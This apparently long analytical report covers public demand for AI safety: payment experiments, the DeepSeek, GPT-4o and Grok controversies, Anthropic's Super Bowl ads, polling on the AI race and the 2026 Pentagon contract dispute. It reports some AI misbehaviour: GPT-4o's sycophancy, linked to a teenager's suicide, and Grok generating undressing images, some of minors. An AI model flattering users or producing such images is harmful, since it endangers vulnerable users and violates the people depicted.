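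Researchers can reduce hypothetical bias by warning people about it, or by counting only the answers that people feel sure of. The most direct remedy is to use real money. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked participants the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, then picked one assistant at random. Anyone whose bid at least matched the cost of providing that assistant bought the subscription at that cost, and everyone else paid nothing and got no subscription.

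This makes it best for people to bid what the product is worth to them. Suppose a subscription is worth £2 to someone. If they bid £5 and the price is £4, they overpay by £2. If they bid £1 and the price is £1.50, they miss a bargain. Bidding £2 avoids both mistakes, because the bid decides only whether they buy, not what they pay.

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, used real money to test how people react to the risk of a data leak. Their 610 participants chose between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar) and one worth 35 coins that an AI had personalized using their data. Using the AI carried a risk that the data would leak and a seller would later charge 30 coins more. Some people knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In comparison groups, the same 30-coin loss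 came from a random surcharge instead of a leak.

When people knew the exact risk, about half of each group used the AI. When they knew only that it was between 10% and 50%, 56% used the AI if the danger was a surcharge, 42% if it was a leak of their preferences, and 34% if it was a leak of their age, gender and income. The drop from 56% to 42% is barely statistically significant, but the drop to 34% is clear. People seem to be especially wary of a privacy risk when they don't know how likely it is. AI companies' safety policies describe risks much more vaguely than a 10% to 50% range, and a promise might reassure customers by making the danger more definite, even if it didn't remove it.

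Erlei and colleagues also invited bids for a label that would identify safe AI systems in a second round. The average bid was close to 15 coins, the most the label could be worth in money, and people who had used the AI bid 17.7. The researchers see this as strong demand for verified safety, but people in the comparison groups bid about as much to avoid the random surcharge. Much of the demand may therefore be for certainty about money rather than safety.

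## DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Grok: products people wanted despite safety criticism

Outside an experiment, a product's price, its novelty and friends' opinions can draw people's attention away from criticism of it. Millions of people downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot in early 2025, even though officials were warning about how it handled personal data. That August, ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that critics thought too sycophantic. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, reached its highest share of the American app market during a scandal over sexualised images.

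Some of these users may not have heard the safety criticism, and others may have heard it and not cared, so they didn't necessarily want an unsafe product. Safeguards may also make a product worse in its users' eyes, which would be more awkward for careful companies.

### DeepSeek's rise and fall

DeepSeek released its free app on 10 January 2025. On 27 January it overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Economy Middle East reported that it had ranked 31st a few days earlier. Sensor Tower (2025), an app-analytics firm, estimated that the app had more than 23 million downloads worldwide in its first 19 days, over twice as many as ChatGPT had in its first 19 days. Only about 2 million of DeepSeek's downloads were in the United States.

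Officials soon objected to how DeepSeek handled data. Bloomingbit reported concerns in South Korea that DeepSeek collected extensive information about its users and that the Chinese government could access it. South Korean ministries and companies blocked the app. In mid-February the country's privacy regulator had it removed from Korean app stores while DeepSeek worked on the problems, the Associated Press reported. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea*. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and said they had been meant to improve the service.

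Daily Korean users of DeepSeek's app fell from 191,556 on 28 January to 74,688 on 4 February, before the regulator acted. Asia Business Daily's *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'... User Numbers Plummet* attributes the fall to the spreading warnings. But Bloomingbit's daily figures show that about four-fifths of the loss came in the first two days, which looks more like curiosity wearing off. Korean warnings also can't have caused the worldwide fall in visits to DeepSeek's website, which peaked at 49 million on 28 January and dropped 17% the next day, according to TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*.

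Warnings and blocks may have made the fall in DeepSeek's Korean use steeper. The app lost 31% of its daily users in South Korea on 29 January, nearly twice the proportion that the website lost worldwide, though apps and websites may lose visitors at different rates. ChatGPT's daily users in South Korea were rising at the time, so a general loss of interest in chatbots doesn't explain the drop. Unlike a warning, an employer's block stops office workers from using an app at work whatever they think of the risk.

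DeepSeek's popularity also fell in China, where few people would avoid a Chinese app for fear of sending their data to China. Average monthly downloads there dropped from about 81 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about 23 million by July, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*, which links the decline to delays in releasing DeepSeek's next model and to complaints about quality. Elsewhere, too, the novelty probably faded and rivals improved.

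The app-analytics firm Apptopia estimates in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) that DeepSeek had about 114,000 daily app users in the United States in March 2026, or 1% of the total for the leading chatbot apps, down from 179,000 the previous September. DeepSeek remained popular in other countries, and by April it had more daily users worldwide than Grok, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026).

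Many of DeepSeek's first users probably didn't know about the criticism. They downloaded a free app within days of its becoming famous, before the Korean regulator had published any findings. Even in 2026, most users in Zou's survey didn't know their assistant's policy on training. People who kept using DeepSeek after a year of bad publicity are more likely to have been indifferent to the criticism, though some may have reasonably judged that nothing they typed was sensitive.

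DeepSeek also did little to reassure users, yet it got tens of millions of downloads. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) compared what four AI developers published about protecting users. DeepSeek's American website did not discuss responsible AI, and its terms gave people no way to opt out of having their data used.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

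GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for over a year, and many people liked its warmth, which critics thought was dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. That same month a 16-year-old, Adam Raine, died by suicide after repeatedly confiding in ChatGPT, which did not encourage him to seek professional help, according to Aaronson and Moreno. His family sued OpenAI that August, and seven other plaintiffs sued over the next few months.

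On 6–7 August, shortly before the Raine family sued, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. It described the change as an upgrade, not a safety measure. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined what the protesters objected to, using the English-language posts on X that included the hashtag between 6 and 14 August. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read them all and sorted them into ten categories, and a post could belong to several or none.

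About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work. People had learned its quirks and built routines around it, and one called it a partner in their creative business. Some found GPT-5 less creative and reliable, and others disliked its manner. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one wrote. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment, and 6% described both attachment and dependence for work. Users who were attached to the model wrote about losing a friend, or thanked it for helping them through depression. Some had given it a name and didn't believe the same companion could exist on another model.

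Anger at losing the choice ran through both kinds of complaint. Lai tested whether this anger had turned private disappointment into a campaign about users' rights. She used lists of phrases to score each post from 0 to 3 by how strongly it described a loss of choice, then checked whether it also used the language of rights, consent or fairness. Of the 31 posts with the top score, which used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used such language, compared with 15% of the 41 posts with the next score and 15% of the 1,410 with lower scores. Posts that complained of lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or attachment.

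Lai calls the removal of choice a "key catalyst" of the protest, but her data can't establish that, as she partly acknowledges. The posts are better evidence of what the angriest users said than of why the campaign grew. The 52% amounts to 16 posts, and the average account posted about four times, so a few determined people could have written most of them. Although no phrase counted towards both scores, complaining about being forced into something is already close to complaining about one's rights.

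Posts under a campaign hashtag are also a poor guide to how common the anger was, because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and the people who post are likely to be the most upset. Still, OpenAI changed its plans within days, so the protest mattered commercially or at least embarrassed the company.

Few of the protesters talked about moving to a rival. Lai says this is because a companion that exists only on OpenAI's servers can't be taken elsewhere, so users can only get it back by complaining. The market data fit this explanation reasonably well. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app every day only began its run of monthly falls in November 2025, three months after the protest. ChatGPT's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps in the US fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, according to Apptopia's March brief, but mainly because rivals grew.

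OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The posts Lai studied all date from the first protest, so they can't show whether users' attachment to the model had weakened by then.

The Raine lawsuit had not yet been filed, but at least some #Keep4o protesters knew that people considered attachments to AI unhealthy, and they disagreed. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the protest very well. One protester wrote that the connection between humans and AI was "not a bug". These protesters thought the quality critics wanted OpenAI to remove was the best thing about the product. People who complained about their work had more ordinary objections, unrelated to safety.

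### Grok and the image scandal

In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Interest rose sharply after Musk shared an AI image of himself in a bikini. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports researcher Genevieve Oh's count that Grok's X account posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over 24 hours in early January. Some of the images showed minors. Several governments opened investigations, and X stopped the account from producing such pictures, but the separate Grok chatbot still made them on request in February, according to Reuters reporting in The Financial Express' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026).

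Grok's US market share rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026. News reports often mention this growth alongside the scandal, implying that Americans rewarded Grok for it. Fortune (2026) attributes the figures to Apptopia and says the newsletter Big Technology reported them first. Apptopia's own account, *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), defines the 15.2% as a share of daily active users of chatbot apps. This excludes use of chatbots in a web browser and use of Grok inside X.

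Reuters published different figures from the same firm, 1.9% and 17.8%. Its shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they evidently exclude all other apps. In Apptopia's wider comparison, Grok's 15.2% is 17.7% of the three apps' combined share, which almost exactly matches Reuters' 17.8%, so the two reports describe the same set of estimates.

The shares depend heavily on which apps Apptopia counts. Its January brief put ChatGPT's American share at about 35% and its February brief at 45.3%, although ChatGPT was losing ground at the time. Grok's 15.2% share also doesn't mean that 15% of Americans used it. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 8% of adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever used Grok.

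Still, Grok grew very fast. Blacker reports that the whole market grew by 152% over the year. If that applies to the same American daily users, Grok had about 24 times as many in January 2026 as a year earlier, while ChatGPT had about 65% more despite its falling share. Grok's growth was so fast partly because it started from almost nothing, with no separate app until the turn of 2025.

| Month | Grok's share of US daily app users | Circumstances |
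|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1.6% | Grok's separate app is new |
| December 2025 | 12% | The image trend starts at the end of the month |
| January 2026 | 15.2% | Height of the scandal |
| February 2026 | 15.3% | X has limited the images that Grok's account can make |
| March 2026 | 13.5% | xAI starts charging for its image tool, and Claude's share more than doubles |
| May 2026 | 10.6% | Apptopia now counts Meta AI too |
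| June 2026 | 8.7% | Apptopia now counts Meta AI too |

About three-quarters of the increase came before the scandal. Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X puts Grok in its navigation bar and includes premium access in some subscriptions. New models also helped. Grok's use rose by nearly 40% in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, according to BusinessGhana's *Google and Grok are catching up to ChatGPT*.

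The scandal may have added to Grok's growth by publicising what it would generate. Worldwide downloads peaked at more than 20 million in January 2026 and fell to about 8.3 million in April. Social Media Today's *Grok downloads fall nearly 60%* connects the drop with X's decision to restrict some functions to paying users. In February an xAI executive boasted that Grok had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, six times the figure for Google's tool. He didn't say how many were sexualised, and no published data seem to show how many people came for those images rather than for other pictures or because they saw Grok on X.

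Use of Grok did fall after the scandal, but not immediately. Downloads began to decline in February, while the number of daily American users kept increasing that month and began to fall in March. Grok's share dropped from 15.3% to 13.5% in March, but Apptopia estimates that the market grew by 5%, so Grok lost only about 7% of its daily users. The decline then got worse, and Grok lost 28% of its American daily users between April and June, according to Apptopia's July brief.

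Grok's user losses started in March, two months after the outrage peaked, so outrage probably wasn't the cause. Other explanations fit the timing better. In March, xAI ended free access to its image generator and put it behind a $30-a-month subscription, according to *גרוק של מאסק בנפילה חופשית* (2026), from the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. Claude's popularity also jumped that month. Apptopia found that by May, 11.1% of Grok's American users were also using Claude, a share that had risen by 171% since the start of the year. The people leaving Grok were mostly casual users, who come and go quickly on every chatbot. In April, half of the people who used chatbot apps only occasionally stopped using them within a month, according to Apptopia's May brief.

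However, SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, told investors that Grok's features had 117 million monthly users as of 31 March, up from 89 million at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*, 2026). If this count includes Grok's features on X, many people may have kept using Grok there without opening its app. The app also recovered slightly in August, when xAI released a new model. Apptopia recorded its first rise in downloads since January and in daily users since February.

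Grok has had less success getting people to pay. Recon Analytics surveyed more than 260,000 Americans and found that 0.174% paid for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, compared with over 6% for ChatGPT, according to Republic World's *Musk's Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* (2026). Grok's share was 0.173% a year earlier, so the growth in free use had produced almost no growth in subscriptions. By November, however, SpaceX's Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users, according to Osmonbekov's *Grok Bot is growing fast* (2026).

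Grok is the clearest of these cases of indifference to safety. The story spread widely on X, where many of Grok's users spend their time, so few of them can have missed it. But the harm fell on the people in the photographs, most of whom had no say in the matter, and someone who used Grok to ask about football lost nothing by staying. xAI's net trust fell, but people who disapproved of Grok and had never used it couldn't stop using it. A smaller group seems to have wanted what the critics objected to and to have seen any safeguard as a defect.

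### Safeguards as a cost to users

Users had objected to a protective change before GPT-4o. In 2023 Replika, an AI companion app, removed erotic role-play. Lai cites research which found that users experienced the change as the death of their companion and accused the company of betraying them. A company may lose goodwill by adding a safeguard, even among the people it is trying to protect, though their dislike doesn't show that the safeguard was a mistake.

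People see a safeguard's drawbacks most easily when it changes something they use every day. A chatbot that refuses a request or answers more coldly is worse for anyone who wanted the request granted or liked the warmth. Users usually don't see the benefit, such as a crisis that a more careful reply prevented. They may also blame the change on incompetence, as some GPT-4o users did when they called GPT-5 a regression.

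This applies much less to the companies' best-known safety commitments. If Anthropic or OpenAI delays a dangerous model, customers keep the product they have and miss an improvement they have never seen, which should be easier to accept than losing a companion or a free image generator. Safeguards against weapons-making affect ordinary users only when they block an innocent question by mistake. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Grok are therefore better evidence of how people react to limits on their own use than of how they would react to slower development.

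Letting people choose when to accept a safeguard can make it less unpopular. Research that Lai reviews suggests that people resent a change less when they can opt in, and she recommends archives of old conversations or continued access to old models. But this choice can defeat the safeguard's purpose, as when OpenAI satisfied protesters by restoring GPT-4o and gave the most attached users back the model that critics thought was worst for them.

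xAI's solution was to charge. That reduced the number of people who could make images, but it raised the price for harmless uses as much as for harmful ones, and anyone willing to pay could still use the tool. It also makes the fall in Grok's use hard to interpret, because people who left in March could have been avoiding the subscription fee, missing the old freedom, or both. To separate these motives, xAI would have had to block the sexualised images everywhere and leave the rest of the tool free.

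## News and advertising about rivalry between AI companies

Most criticism of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Grok came from officials, researchers and journalists, but AI companies sometimes criticize each other. In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to show ads in ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2026), Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the campaign and was in the top ten soon afterwards. Because the campaign was about advertising rather than the catastrophic risks that Anthropic's best-known promises cover, it is better evidence that rivalry can increase a company's popularity than that a reputation for safety can.

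### What Anthropic claimed and how OpenAI replied

Anthropic released four commercials on 4 February and planned to run two of them during the Super Bowl on 8 February, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). The commercials made fun of chatbots that slip advertising into their answers. Goldman's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (2026) reports that they shared the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" and had one-word headlines such as "Betrayal" and "Treachery". None of them named OpenAI, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, insisted on television that the campaign wasn't about any other company. That is hard to believe, since OpenAI had begun testing ads in a cheaper tier of ChatGPT a few weeks earlier.

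OpenAI's plans were milder than the commercials suggested. Tom's Guide's *So clearly dishonest* reports that the company's rules were to label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and show none in chats about sensitive topics such as health or politics. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and Enterprise would see no ads. Altman called the campaign "funny" but "clearly dishonest". Its tagline was accurate, but he had a point about the impression the campaign gave.

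Altman also attacked Anthropic, calling it "authoritarian". He wrote that it "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who can't pay for a subscription. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." A member of OpenAI's Codex staff contrasted his company's positive outlook on AI with Anthropic's negative one, and Brockman reposted the remark. Anthropic had presented the rivalry as a question of which company was trustworthy. OpenAI's people tried to make it about which was more generous, less controlling or more hopeful.

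Much of the coverage was about the quarrel. Goldman describes invented headlines on X, a fake news website and a parody product called Claude With Ads, and compares the two companies' valuations, user numbers and latest models. Someone who followed all this would have learned that the companies disliked each other, and perhaps that one of them had ads, but very little about how either company tests its models.

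Anthropic had already used the theme in May 2025, when it put up billboards in San Francisco with the slogans "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama", which many people took as a reference to OpenAI's boardroom crisis of 2023. The Super Bowl campaign took the same message to a national audience and added a concrete promise.

### What the campaign did for Claude

The app-analytics firm Appfigures estimated Claude's daily downloads before and after the game, and Ariel (2026), in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off*, gives the figures:

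| Date in 2026 | Estimated downloads a day | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | 63,000 | Before the campaign |
| Early February | 116,000 | Anthropic shows the commercials online and releases a new model, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 8 February | Over 170,000 | Super Bowl |
| 17 February | 225,000 | Highest day |

About a third of the increase came before the game. The new model is an obvious alternative explanation for that part, and Perez (2026), in *Anthropic's Super Bowl ads mocking AI with ads*, credits both the commercials and the model. Ariel attributes the later peak to word of mouth and press coverage, which is plausible but untested.

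His better argument is a comparison with other apps. In the week of the game, Claude's downloads were 211% higher than in mid-January, while ChatGPT's were 2% lower, DeepSeek's were flat, and Gemini's, Grok's and Perplexity's fell by 12% to 18%. A general surge of interest in chatbots therefore doesn't explain Claude's rise. OpenAI also released a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in the week before the game, and ChatGPT's downloads didn't rise. This is weak evidence that a model release alone wouldn't have tripled Claude's downloads, though OpenAI's release was mainly for programmers.

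Claude took few new customers directly from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 56 million downloads in January, or 1.8 million a day, so a 2% fall is about 36,000 a day. Even if all those people had chosen Claude instead, they would account for only about a quarter of Claude's gain of about 133,000 a day. The estimates can't show how many existing ChatGPT users added Claude or left ChatGPT, because those people already had the ChatGPT app.

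Other measures suggest a smaller effect. MEXC's *Claude AI Jumps to No. 7 App Store* (2026) reports that American downloads were 32% higher in the three days after the game than in the three days before it, and that daily users rose by 11%. The commercials had been online for several days before the game, which raised the starting point. The 11% is probably the better guide to how many people used Claude because of the campaign. Appfigures also estimates that daily revenue rose from $270,000 to a peak of $545,000, though some of that increase may have come from existing users upgrading to get the new model.

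Downloads were still above 200,000 a day when Ariel wrote on 20 February. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, the app was still in the top ten about a week later, when a dispute over a Pentagon contract took it to first place. After that, nobody could separate the people who came for the commercials from those who came for the dispute, so it is impossible to say how long the campaign's effect would have lasted.

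A promise to keep a chatbot free of ads is easy to market. Anyone can check it by opening the app, it clearly distinguishes one product from another, and the customer gets the benefit. Users in Zou's experiment said they would pay extra for a plan with no sponsored answers. A promise to withhold a dangerous model has none of these advantages. The campaign's success is therefore encouraging for a company that markets itself as trustworthy, but a similar commercial about bioweapon safeguards would probably have done much worse.

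### How often the news tells these stories

People often describe competition in AI as a race between companies or countries, in which the main question is who is ahead. Another common description is a contest between a careful company and a reckless one. The first makes a company that delays a model look like it is falling behind, while the second makes it look sensible.

Critics of the AI race story have mostly focused on its use in politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper, argues that since 2022 politicians and industry leaders, especially in the United States, have used the idea of an arms race to resist regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American officials came to believe, after ChatGPT's release, that the first country to build human-level AI would gain lasting dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*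 (2025) quotes an argument that the contest with China is largely a Western fiction and that the real race is among American companies. An opinion piece in The Washington Times used the race story to present young Americans' hostility to AI as a gift to China.

No published study seems to have compared how often news stories describe AI development as a race with how often they contrast careful companies with reckless ones. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) comes closest to measuring the race stories. It describes software that looks for a "competition" frame in AI news, meaning any passage about two or more parties competing over AI. A sentence about a Chinese company beating Facebook and IBM in a speech-processing contest would count, but one about a trade war between the US and China would count only if it concerned AI. The software doesn't distinguish companies from countries, and its definition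 doesn't identify stories about carefulness.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 English-language articles about AI from 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024, along with 4,000 articles on other subjects. They used two AI models to identify each article's lesson. North American articles leaned towards lessons about risk, greed and scepticism, while words such as "progress" and "competitiveness" were more typical of the other regions. By this rough measure, American newspapers don't seem to have been unusually likely to describe AI development as a race.

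North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely than articles from elsewhere to include a cautionary lesson. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman controlled for how negative each article was. North American news is more negative about most topics, and its articles about AI were negative less often than its other articles (33% against 41%). Articles that accuse AI companies of recklessness may therefore partly reflect newspapers' usual negativity.

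*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that language about danger and risk took up a significantly larger share of AI coverage after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones about its social, economic and environmental costs. It also cites a 2018 study of British news in which right-leaning outlets emphasized geopolitics and national security, though later research on headlines found no strong political divide. If the 2018 pattern holds in America, conservatives read more about the race with China than liberals do.

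All of these collections end in 2024, before the Super Bowl campaign and most of the public quarrels between Anthropic and OpenAI. Stories that contrast a careful company with a reckless one may have become much more common since then, but that is only an impression from reading the news.

### What the race story does to opinion

Many Americans think it is important for the US to lead in AI, as RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said this was important. For safety, it matters whether people change their minds about caution when told it might make their country lose the AI race.

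The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant giving up America's lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found similar results in March 2025, when most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. Swartz gives no percentages for the trade-off question, so the size of the majority is unclear.

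FGS Global, a communications consultancy, ran a comparable survey, *Radar Pulse*, of 7,052 people in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the UK and the US. Overall, 63% thought AI safety should take precedence over the global AI race, and FGS says this was as true in the US as elsewhere. The firm tells its business clients that arguments about geopolitical competition aren't working. Only 7% of respondents supported letting companies regulate themselves on cybersecurity. Camille Putois, a partner at the firm, presented the survey in *L'IA a gagné les marchés*, an article published in October 2026 in the French journal Le Grand Continent.

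The FGS result is about a global race, which respondents can dislike without imagining any loss to their own country. In September 2026, the polling firm Public First asked more directly, in a six-country Western poll for Politico, whether people would accept their own country falling behind in exchange for safer AI. In France, 43% would accept this and 40% would rather take risks to keep up (50% of men and 31% of women), according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. About 53% of British and Canadian respondents would accept it. The shares accepting it in these three countries are 10 to 20 points below FGS's 63%. The two firms used different samples and answer options, but it makes sense that caution is less popular when it means one's own country falling behind.

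*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll in which more Americans supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. This seems to point the same way as Change Research's poll, but it is weaker evidence. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents people whose work AI threatens, commissioned the poll, and the popularity of each statement doesn't show which one people would give up if they had to choose.

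None of these polls measures the effect of the race story itself, because they asked everyone the same question and so can't show what people would have said without the mention of China. Some pollsters have asked people both before and after mentioning China. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people which policies they preferred, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, which the project calls a "14% increase". This probably means 14 percentage points, from 19%. If it means 14% of the original figure, support rose only about 4 points, from 29%. Either way, two-thirds still didn't choose the fastest option.

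When pollsters ask the same question before and after presenting an argument, people may guess which answer the pollsters hope for. This may have affected FGS's finding that 37% of people had a more positive view of AI after FGS told them about its benefits.

Random assignment avoids this problem. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* used a survey experiment to test messages about an arms race between the two countries, and the researchers concluded that communicating its dangers requires explaining the policy trade-offs. They also suggested that news stories about China catching up might explain how Americans rated Chinese AI. The experiment was about military rivalry and took place years before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone used a chatbot, so it is a poor guide to how stories about OpenAI and Anthropic affect their customers.

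Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how those stories affect trust, though one would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show one group a news article about a race between the two companies, a second group an article describing one as careful and the other as reckless, and a third group something unrelated, then ask everyone how much they trust each company and the industry. They would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in trust from 30% to 35%.

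### Does the careful company gain, or do they all lose?

Some marketing commentators were sure that Anthropic had gained from its Super Bowl ad. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad got under Sam Altman's skin*, the marketing professor Scott Galloway calls the commercial a "seminal moment" in the AI wars. Ariel concludes from the downloads that an ad-free promise appeals to people who have a choice. This is better supported than Galloway's remark, which is an opinion about the ad. Altman's irritation doesn't show that any customer agreed with the ad.

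Downloads also don't measure trust. In co/efficient's poll three months after the game, Google ranked ahead of Anthropic on responsible AI development. Anthropic ranked far above OpenAI in that month's Axios Harris reputation survey, but the Pentagon dispute, which happened between the game and the survey, could explain the whole gap. Later polls don't show that the campaign persuaded many Americans that Anthropic was more careful than its rivals.

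The opposite claim is that these quarrels make people trust every AI company less. Anthropic implied that its rival would betray users, and OpenAI's leaders replied that Anthropic was dishonest and authoritarian. Someone who believes both accusations will trust neither company. Even someone who believes only Anthropic has learned that an AI company might betray them, and may wonder whether Anthropic would do so in a bad year. The polls don't settle whether the claim is true, because the fall in trust that Gallup recorded covers every kind of business that uses AI, and Pew finished asking about AI companies in February 2026, too early to capture much effect from the commercials.

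*The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most thought China led the US in AI capability, but China trailed the US on trust. People evidently judge capability and trustworthiness separately for countries, and they may do the same for companies.

The best-documented obstacle to the careful company's strategy is public suspicion of its motives. In the Politico poll, 49% of French respondents thought that AI company employees who warn about human extinction sincerely believe in the danger, but 25% of respondents, and 34% of those aged 25 to 34, thought the warnings were a marketing ploy to make the products seem powerful. People who think this might also see a company's own warnings as advertising.

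Competitors can encourage the suspicion. By the time of that poll, Altman had supported Amodei's call to slow down, so neither side in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI was obviously the reckless one anymore. The French company Mistral, which rejects a pause, accused both of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle their competitors.

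## The Pentagon contract dispute of February and March 2026

Less than three weeks after its Super Bowl commercials, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. Anthropic lost its contract, OpenAI signed one of its own, and the next day Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store. Customers seem to have rewarded Anthropic for refusing some uses of its model, but it is much less clear how many of them changed products or whether safety was their reason.

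### From the ultimatum to the court ruling

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow unrestricted use of its models, according to Brookings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the deadline was 5:01 p.m. on Friday. It also reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military wanted AI for "all lawful purposes" but had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in deploying autonomous weapons.

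Anthropic refused on Thursday. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named two uses that the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, so a promise to stay within the law didn't satisfy him. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anybody's life. He said that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though they may one day prove critical to national defence.

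Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and said that it wanted to continue working with the military. The department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it normally reserves for firms linked to foreign adversaries. It had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

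On Friday, President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" and ordered federal agencies to phase out its technology within six months. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that hours later Altman, who had earlier supported Anthropic's position, announced that OpenAI had its own agreement to put models on the classified network. The contract was worth up to $200 million.

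OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on Saturday, lists the same two limits and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argued that its safeguards were stronger than Anthropic's had been, because it would run the models in the cloud behind its own safety systems, with security-cleared staff involved. The contract was looser than this summary. It allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but didn't mention records the government buys, which were Amodei's main example.

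OpenAI and the department amended the agreement on Monday 2 March. The new language prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans and specifically covers purchased personal data. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under this contract. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) quotes Altman admitting that the original announcement "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Tech Policy Press asked what words such as "deliberate" would mean for Americans whose data the military collects incidentally in a large dataset. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's changing account of the deal only raised more concerns about its willingness to do the government's bidding.

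People who deleted ChatGPT that Saturday are unlikely to have compared the two companies' terms, because OpenAI published its terms only that day and changed them two days later. They were reacting to a simpler story in which one company had refused the Pentagon and the other had taken its place.

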